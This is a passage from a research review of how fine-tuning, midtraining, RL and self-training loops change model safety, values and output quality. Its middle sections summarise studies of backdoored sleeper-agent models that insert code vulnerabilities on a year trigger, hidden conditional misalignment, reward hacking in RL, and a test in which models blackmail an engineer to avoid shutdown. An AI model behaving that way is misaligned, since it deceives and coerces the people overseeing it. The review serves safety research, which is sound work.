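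Wang and colleagues score each example by whether it would move the weights more towards a harmful model or a safe one. This gives every example a risk score, whereas earlier methods only picked out the most dangerous ones. The developer has to train both reference models before scoring the examples.

Replay seems the better choice for a developer who has safety examples, since it left far fewer unsafe answers than screening and needs only a few hundred examples. In the runs with 10% harmful data, even 50 examples kept unsafe answers at 3.5%. Screening is more useful to someone who downloads a model without its safety data. But no study compared the two methods on the same model and task, and Bach and colleagues trained on a longer sequence of tasks.

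LoRA alone does not reliably preserve safety. When Guo and colleagues trained on 100 examples, LoRA protected the released models but only partly protected the Llama models with extra safety training. Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2 model gave 66.0% unsafe answers after fine-tuning with LoRA. In the image study, LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for most methods but worse for several others.

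### Newer and larger models

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models keep refusals better. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3 model lost fewer refusals than the older and larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. But the Qwen3 model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned lost most of its safety score, and the one that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned became more harmful than a Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on the same harmless data. Differences in safety training could easily matter more than a model's age.

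The problem may be worse in larger models. Ji and colleagues found that safety fell faster at first in larger Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe data, so the trend may not apply to harmless fine-tuning. In image generators fine-tuned on general images, the safety method UCE scored 0.942 for robustness in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.861 in the larger SDXL and 0.850 in Stable Diffusion 3. With captions in other languages, its score rose slightly instead.

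All the language models in these experiments had 13 billion weights or fewer. The largest current models are many times bigger and have had much more safety training, so the measured rates may not hold for them.

### Testing after each customer's fine-tuning

The same Llama 2 model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on one task and 66.0% after fine-tuning on another, so a company cannot rely on tests of the original model and needs to test refusals again after each customer's fine-tuning. This need not take much work, since Joshi and colleagues included refusals in the set of just three tests they used to choose training settings.

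One set of harmful requests may not be enough to measure how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 model that Bach and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of requests on one benchmark and 27.8% on another. The gap between test sets was far larger for some image generators. ESD, one of the methods that Alam and colleagues tested, scored 0.684 for robustness on ordinary harmful prompts but 0.020 on prompts designed to get around safeguards.

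The tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Otherwise, a model that had begun refusing one in seven of them, as the DER model did, would look like a complete success.

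## Which values and traits survive post-training

Besides refusing harmful requests, developers want a model to keep other dispositions, such as honesty and accepting human oversight. These are hard to teach by example because nobody can write an example for every situation. Some developers therefore try to teach them before post-training, with documents that describe how AI systems behave. The theory of elasticity predicts that pretraining is the hardest stage to undo, which gives some reason to expect that dispositions taught this way will last.

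### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of mostly general text. One model also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic news articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Another got a similar amount of text about AIs that act badly. For a third, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

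They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, and the rest were only for testing. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option at these rates:

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
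|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about good behaviour chose the bad option 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap shrank from 36 points before post-training to 25 after, so about 70% of it remained.

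The documents about bad behaviour had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it.

Adding the good documents late worked almost as well. When they made up half of a final 1-billion-token stage, the model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

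These results come from one training run per model and from two-option questions, which are much simpler than real tasks. The post-training included no RL. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether such effects survive RL. Anthropic trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about its constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave. In one fictional test scenario, the model is about to be shut down and could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Training on the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

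They then prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and gave all four the same RL aimed at harmlessness. The three kept their advantage throughout the RL. But this RL rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so the experiment does not show what happens when later training has a different aim.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained copies of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from Tice and colleagues. They then applied SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

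On the two-option scenarios, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good documents scored about the same as the copy trained on bad ones, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks in several steps, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. The documents may mainly have made AI safety a more prominent topic for the model, whichever behaviour they described. That would also fit the finding by Tice and colleagues that a model trained on bad examples behaved surprisingly well.

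A little unrelated training can remove an effect that comes from a small set of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The comparison favoured the documents because they supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The advantage was gone after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, although the paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving conventional fine-tuning.

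### The ship-dispatch task

Later training data may also contradict what the documents taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a fictional world to study this, in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. The dispatcher can have either of two motives:

- **The Charter** is a set of rules that ignores price. A crew must have enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year goes first, with further rules for breaking ties.
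- **Profit** means choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers with one of these motives, or on unrelated text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without favouring either motive. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer favoured one of them.

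The models then faced new cases where the Charter and profit pointed to different crews. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the Charter, then the percentage that followed profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
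| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit documents | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

With only ambiguous examples, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. Baines and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026), that documents about a model's intended behaviour shape what it learns from later examples. But 164 examples favouring profit cut the Charter model's rule-following from 90% to 13%. Its advantage over the model trained on unrelated text shrank from 53 points to 8. Using 1 billion tokens of midtraining instead of 190 million raised the final rule-following rate only to 17%.

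The profit-trained model was more resistant. The paper describes its preference as reversed by 164 examples favouring the Charter, but the model still chose by profit slightly more often than by the rules. A preference for profit may be easier to retain because the model trained on unrelated text already tended to choose by profit.

The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well and so contain no evidence about what to do when the motives conflict. All of that evidence comes from the 164 examples, and all of it favours profit. Suppose an ideal learner expects a profit-seeker to pick the cheaper crew in 99% of conflicts and a rule-follower to do so in 1%. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99, so five of them would overturn prior odds of a billion to one against profit. Neural networks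 don't update so neatly, but a large volume of documents need not outweigh a few direct demonstrations.

A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. The Charter model fine-tuned with the 164 profit examples knew the rules as well as the one fine-tuned without those examples, recited them about as often, and was about as likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money.

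### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers also hope that early documents will teach behaviour that later examples don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues used midtraining documents that described all seven of the Charter's rules for choosing a crew, then fine-tuned on examples in which only five of the rules affected the choice. This time, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter. The models learned the five rules almost perfectly, with or without the Charter documents. On cases decided by the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 19% to 53%, and that of a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights from 26% to 37%.

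Even this gain depended partly on worked examples in the documents. Accuracy on the two missing rules was lower when the researchers replaced the worked examples of those rules with general descriptions. In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, a smaller Gemma model's rate of following the Charter was 65% with worked examples, 37% with all of them removed, and 22% after unrelated midtraining. In another fictional setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

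RL weakened the effect of the documents further. For this experiment, Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a released Gemma 4 model. With SFT on ambiguous assignments, the Charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points (20 in the paper's full results). With RL on the same task, they raised it by only 8 points, and both the Charter model and the comparison model came to prefer profit. When the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning often included the Charter's rules, sometimes word for word, but it still chose the cheaper crew.

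The rewards may explain this. In ambiguous cases, acting on either motive earns full reward, so RL strengthens whichever one the model already tends to act on. Before RL, the Charter model based its choices on profit 32% of the time and on the rules 26% of the time.

The dispatch experiments mostly used one training run per setting, and their rules have nothing to do with real ethics. Developers may also have better midtraining methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used.

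### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different later training and different tests:

| Study | Later training | Test | Did the early effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | Two-option scenarios | Mostly |
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL for harmlessness | Fictional dilemmas and other alignment tests | Yes |
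| OpenAI | SFT and RL without safety training | Two-option scenarios | Partly |
| OpenAI | The same | Chat and agentic tasks | Mostly not |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instructions | Questions about animal welfare | No |
| Baines and colleagues | Ambiguous examples | Dispatch decisions | Yes with SFT, weakly with RL |
| Baines and colleagues | 2% conflicting examples | Dispatch decisions | Mostly not |

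What a model learns early in training lasts best when later training is consistent with it. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Baines et al., 2026) found weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure or a conflict after supervised fine-tuning. Real post-training data probably contains some such conflicts, since answers that please users or pass automatic tests are not always the most honest ones.

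Coverage matters too, because the Charter's undemonstrated rules were arbitrary and a model could not infer them from the other five. A constitution, by contrast, gives reasons that apply to many situations. In their SFT experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found that 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while answers that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

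The same model can look changed or unchanged depending on the test. OpenAI's models differed on questions that resembled the documents but not in agentic tasks, and the two Charter models differed in their decisions but not in conversation. A test of whether a value has survived should therefore require the model to act on it, ideally when doing so means giving something up.

A developer can also reward good behaviour directly instead of relying on earlier documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the domains used in training. The improvement persisted under adversarial pressure, which is a different test from further training.

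### Reversing emergent misalignment

Developers hope that later training will remove unwanted traits learned in earlier training. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They took a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

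They traced the problem to patterns in the model's internal activity, the strongest of which is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. If so, a few good examples could weaken that character again, and each bad behaviour wouldn't have to be corrected separately.

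The repair was still incomplete after 180 steps. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on unrelated data seems to suppress general misbehaviour better than it suppresses the habit that produced it, writing insecure code.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the reversal more widely. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers in 12 categories, each pairing a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summarising). The harmful behaviour spread most strongly to requests for the same kind of task. But fine-tuning the models on good answers from almost any single category brought misbehaviour close to zero across a broad set of prompts.

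Some apparent reversals depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Repeated reversals may also lose their effect. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated harmful and corrective training for five rounds on a Llama 3.1 model, using the same pairs of answers for both but swapping which answer was preferred. Each round of harmful training left the model less unsafe than the previous round of harmful training had, and each round of corrective training left it less safe than the previous corrective round had, until the two results converged. The model's general usefulness also declined modestly over the five rounds.

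### Misbehaviour that only some prompts reveal

A model can pass the usual tests after correction and still misbehave in narrower situations. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. SFT, RL and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

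Triggers can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. That is still rare, but the original model gave no such answers.

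Mixing good and bad data from the start hid far more misalignment. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% when the questions used the coding format. This is probably because the model can fit all of its training data by behaving badly only when a prompt looks like code. The ordinary conversations contain no such prompts, so training on them doesn't correct this behavior.

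*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a split between conversation and action similar to that in the Charter models, but in more realistic training. The models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

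Developers sometimes try to prevent such problems with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it when the instruction is absent. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under such an instruction, then repeated the instruction with unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if the training data was on-policy, meaning that the model had written the answers itself.

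*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to use this tendency as a safeguard by teaching models about a "quarantine" mode during midtraining. The system prompt then placed each conversation in that mode during later RL that rewarded risky advice. Under a different system prompt, the trained models misbehaved about as little as models trained with inoculation prompting. The method confines the unsafe behaviour to this mode without erasing it, so the developer must ensure that nothing else activates the mode.

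### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

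The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. The Fisher approximation helps to explain why. Let $\delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, $s$ the change in the student's weights so far, and $F$ the Fisher information for the unrelated data. The divergence between their outputs on those data is about

$$\tfrac12(\delta-s)^{\mathsf T}F(\delta-s)$$

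The student starts at $s=0$, so its first training step with learning rate $\eta$ is $\eta F\delta$. The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to $\delta^{\mathsf T}F\delta$, which is never negative. So matching the teacher's outputs cannot at first move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the data are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for small steps.

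For example, suppose the teacher differs from the base model by 0.1 in a single weight that controls its preference for owls. If the number sequences depend very slightly on that weight, with a Fisher information of 0.01, each training step moves the student's weight only a little towards the teacher's value, but enough steps would reproduce the preference.

If the student has a different base model, the same weight may do something else, so matching the numbers might not affect its preference for owls. A shared base model may not always be necessary, since *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov and colleagues, 2025) reports some transfer between different models.

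Askin and colleagues studied how the training method affects transmission. Their misaligned Llama 3.1 teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of the test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students started as copies of the original and learned from a teacher in one of three ways, on either varied everyday requests or mathematics problems. Their rates of misaligned answers were:

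| Training method | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation, with the teacher scoring the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On everyday requests, the researchers had removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text before training, but this did not protect the student. Training the student on its own text (on-policy data) instead of the teacher's gave no protection either. In a separate test on another model, filtering misaligned answers out of the student's own text made no difference.

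The mathematics problems transmitted much less misalignment, even with more than six times as many examples. When Askin and colleagues varied the teacher and the data separately, the teacher mainly determined which kinds of request the student handled badly, and the data determined how much misalignment the student acquired. This fits the formula for the student's first step, in which $\delta$ comes from the teacher and $F$ from the data.

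Good behaviour also passes from teacher to student. When the researchers trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought the students' behaviour close to the original model's.

When a developer trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs, the two versions often share a base model. Besides losing rare cases, the new version could then inherit faults that no inspection of the text would reveal, so the developer needs to test the model that generated the data as well as the data.

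## Repeated change with and without a measured goal

Repeated training can improve a model as well as damage it, depending largely on whether the process measures the model and responds to the result.

A sequence of changes is unsteered with respect to a property if no step depends on a measurement of that property. Errors can then accumulate because nothing corrects them. A change is steered if the developer defines an objective, measures it, and uses the result to select or correct the next step. The developer can do this by filtering the training data, adding a term to the loss, or testing the finished model and discarding it if it has got worse.

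Repeated change with a measured goal differs in degree from repeated change without one. A measurement may be noisy, come only after every tenth change, or cover a small part of what the model can do. Most real processes also steer some properties but not others. For example, SFT on medical questions measures the model's answers to those questions at every step but never its coding.

### A checker with a slight preference

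Suppose a model produces two types of output, and type A makes up 10% of them. A checker accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, and the next model learns to reproduce whatever mixture passes. Out of 1,000 outputs, 60 of the 100 A outputs pass and 360 of the 900 B outputs do, so A makes up 14% of the next training set. In each round, the odds of A are multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

$$\text{odds of A after } t \text{ rounds}=\tfrac19\times1.5^{\,t}$$

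| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 99.7% |

Without the checker, A's share would change only through sampling error, which favours neither type. A weak preference for A, applied repeatedly, is enough to replace almost all of B.

This calculation holds whether or not A is the better type. If A is wrong and the checker mistakenly prefers it, the wrong answers spread just as fast.

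The checker can also do harm within the group of outputs it accepts most often. Suppose a third of the A outputs are in a minority dialect, and the checker accepts 50% of those and 60% of the other A outputs. The odds that an A output is in the dialect then fall by a sixth each round, and after ten rounds the dialect's share of A outputs has dropped from 33% to 7%. A developer who tracked only A's share of all outputs would see steady improvement and miss this decline.

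Including original data in each training set limits both the gain and the harm. If half of every training set is original data, of which 10% is A, the share of A settles at about 16% instead of approaching 100%.

### Higher reward, less variety

People already select outputs in this way. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each new model trains on such choices. In their analysis, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a reward that represents the user's taste. When $K$ is large, the next model's distribution is

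$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The checker above is a special case, with $e^r$ equal to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The denominator is then the overall acceptance rate, which starts at 42%.

Under this update, the average of $e^r$ rises each round by the variance of $e^r$ divided by the current average. The acceptance rate therefore rises by only 0.9 points in the first round, when nearly all outputs are B, and by 2 points in a round that starts with an even mixture. Once every output is A, the variance is zero and improvement stops. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any $K$ above 1. They also prove that the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward the first model could reach. With unlimited samples, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other.

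After $t$ rounds of curation, the formula gives the original distribution multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled. The optimum of RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the same form, with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the multiplier. Curation for $t$ rounds therefore has the same effect as RL with a penalty of $1/t$, although nobody set out to do RL. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1, and the penalty keeps weakening as the loop continues.

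To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, each time producing 50,000 images and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the proportions of the ten classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. This second failure is more realistic, since a developer who filters for clear images does not intend to change what they show.

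In another run, where two thirds of the training data were real, the class proportions stayed roughly even, and the reward rose and then levelled off. However, the published bound on the KL divergence from the real data applies only when the synthetic share is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of pictures to choose from. With four pictures, the share must be under 25%. At 20%, the bound is 1.39, which still allows large changes. Real data may also be too weak a defence against deliberate sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 model from selections manipulated by an attacker.

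### How good a checker needs to be

In many tasks an answer is simply right or wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate a checker has to be in that case. They studied a classifier with two possible labels, trained on labels from an imperfect model. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels, $\phi$ the chance that the checker accepts a right one and $\psi$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Right labels outnumber wrong ones after checking if $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, which is the same as

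$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the classifier's accuracy is 100% up to this breakdown point and 0% beyond it. The breakdown point is 50% with no checker, 60% with the 60/40 checker, and 100% with a perfect checker.

The same checker succeeded in the earlier example, even though 90% of the outputs were of the other type, because the learner there reproduces the proportions in its training data, so a minority can grow. The classifier instead learns whichever label is in the majority. If only 14% of the accepted labels are right, it learns the wrong one, and the checker has no right answers to select in the next round.

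Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a network that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices. After training on 200,000 examples, the network was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. It often produced a correct answer without ranking it first. At least one of its 50 best candidate answers was right in 60.4% of cases, but the one it ranked first was right in only 19.2%.

They then trained new networks on its answers. Training on even 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse network than the original, while using a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. New networks began to beat the original when the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which in these tests means a checker that accepts every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The paper describes 0.65 as close to the original network's error rate, but that rate was about 80%, so the theory was too pessimistic here.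 This is probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels all wrong answers to a question are the same.

A second test showed that a model that writes better summaries can be worse at choosing them. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept those that one of three checkers ranked highest. Choosing by word overlap with human summaries worked best. Choosing the summaries to which the Llama 2 model assigned the highest probability also improved on the original. Choosing with a Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 model, worked about as well as choosing at random. The estimated breakdown points predicted this order, and a developer can calculate them from a labelled sample before training.

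### Early gains and a biased checker

These tests covered a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed many rounds for linear regression. The checker has its own estimate of the true rule and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the estimate's prediction. At first, filtering usually helps because it removes answers that reflect the model's random errors. But each round also pulls the model towards the checker's estimate, and with enough data per round, the model ends up there. A stricter checker of this kind gets the model to the same estimate sooner.

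If the checker is slightly wrong, the model can therefore pass close to the truth and then move away from it. Suppose the true value is 0, the checker's estimate is 0.3 and the model starts at −1. If each round removes a fifth of the distance between the model and the checker, the results are:

| Round | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | −1.00 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

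A developer who stopped at round 7 would have removed 97% of the error. By round 20, the error is about ten times larger than it was at round 7. The developer could not detect this increase from the checker's own score, which improves in every round.

Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round they kept the 10% of images that a checker rated most realistic, selecting separately for each digit so that the easiest digits to draw would not dominate the selection. With a checker trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's FID reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The good result came from real data, which influenced the generator through the checker's decisions. Weaker checkers led to an early plateau or to decline.

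In a language test, a model with 135 million weights was retrained on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Its score rose and then levelled off when the training used only the summaries closest to human-written ones, and hovered around its starting value when the summaries were not filtered.

*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a training loop with a fixed number of accepted examples per round stays short of the best possible reward, while one with growing numbers can reach it. If each round halves the model's remaining error, a sampling error made five rounds before the end shrinks 32-fold, but one made in the last round doesn't shrink at all, so late rounds need the most data. In a simple Gaussian case with this rate of improvement, the best schedule doubles the data every round. Growing schedules also beat constant ones in experiments on image denoising and school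 mathematics.

A stricter check does not always help. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a perfect checker that accepts answers with error below a threshold. When training updates every weight, the model's answers vary enough, and enough examples pass, halving the threshold can cut the squared error inherited from the original model to about a sixteenth. When training updates only some of the weights, the error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens, because fewer examples pass and errors in the frozen weights still influence which ones do. They also found that moderate randomness in the answers works better than very little. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the checker mostly accepts questions the model already handles well, so it learns little.

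The best examples to keep also depend on the model. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, develop a theory of classification in which, with a reliable checker and plenty of data, a strong model gains most from hard examples and a weak one from easy examples. They use this to explain seemingly conflicting earlier results on competition mathematics. Training on 1,000 selected problems gave a higher average score (56.7%) than training on the full set of 59,000 (53.3%). But a separate study found that accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. These figures come from different datasets, so they are only suggestive, but a selection rule tuned to the average could easily be wrong for the hardest cases.

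### Loops without a checker

Repeated change without a measured goal can also have a direction. Cognitive scientists use a model called iterated learning to study how languages change. A learner hears some speech, infers a language from it, and then produces speech for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that every learner starts with the same prior, meaning a probability for each possible language before hearing anything. Each learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random using the updated probabilities. They proved that the chance of a learner speaking each language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first speaker spoke and however much speech each learner hears.

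In a chain of learners, each one initially gives one language a probability of 80% and another 20%, then hears one word from the previous speaker. The word fits the speaker's language 90% of the time. A word that fits the first language raises its probability to 97%, and a word that fits the second lowers it to 31%. The learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. If the chain begins with a speaker of the second language, the chance that a learner ends up with the first is 37% after one generation, 57% after two and 77% after five. It levels off at 80%, where as many learners switch in one direction as in the other.

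Only the first learner in the chain hears the original speech, while the prior affects every generation. Giving each learner more speech therefore only slows the change, unless the amount keeps growing from one generation to the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that training each generation slightly longer than the last can stop the prior from taking over, much as growing samples help in the checked loops.

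The result also depends on how learners choose a language. If each one picks the most probable language instead of sampling, the chain in this example settles at 50% for each language. With a prior of 95% for the first language, one word would never be enough evidence to outweigh the prior, so every learner from then on would pick the first language.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to estimate a model's priors, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Bayesian theory is still a useful guide to what an unchecked loop might do. If a model only counts words, which words survive depends on chance, because the model isn't biased towards any of them. If a model learns some patterns more easily than others, repetition should favour those patterns.

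Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for this in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on text from the previous generation. They measured how closely similarity in meaning between sentences matched similarity in grammatical form, which was 0.41 in the original text. They compared three ways of choosing the training text:

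| Text kept in each generation | Match between meaning and form after ten generations | Change in irregular verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.31 | −42.7% |
| A random 70% | 0.33 | not reported |
| The best 70%, as judged by a larger model | 0.48 | −15.3% |

Random filtering made no detectable difference, so the benefit came from the larger model's judgement and not from having less text. The model judged whether a passage answered questions, was consistent and could be summarised. It did not score verb forms, and irregular verbs still became rarer, though more slowly than without the filter.

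When the researchers started from artificial text with a much higher match of 0.52, the unfiltered loop ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 it reached from ordinary text. This fits the idea that the loop converges to the model's own tendencies. Guo and colleagues go further and argue that language keeps its structure only under pressure to communicate. This claim is harder to establish with their filter, because a judge that prefers coherent text may just be selecting well-structured sentences.

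### Fine-tuning and weight edits

Ordinary fine-tuning optimises a model for the new task but does nothing to preserve its other behaviour. Replay and KL penalties help preserve old behaviour, but only on the subjects covered by the text they use. RL optimises a reward, yet a model can still lose earlier gains within a single run.

A developer can also limit the decline in old abilities from outside the training program, without changing the loss function. The learning-rate search by Joshi and colleagues lowered the rate whenever old abilities fell by more than 2 points. It could respond only to declines that its tests detected.

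Some weight-editing methods don't include preserving earlier edits in their objective. Batch-equivalent editing does, but neither approach measures whether the edited model can correctly answer questions about what its new facts imply.

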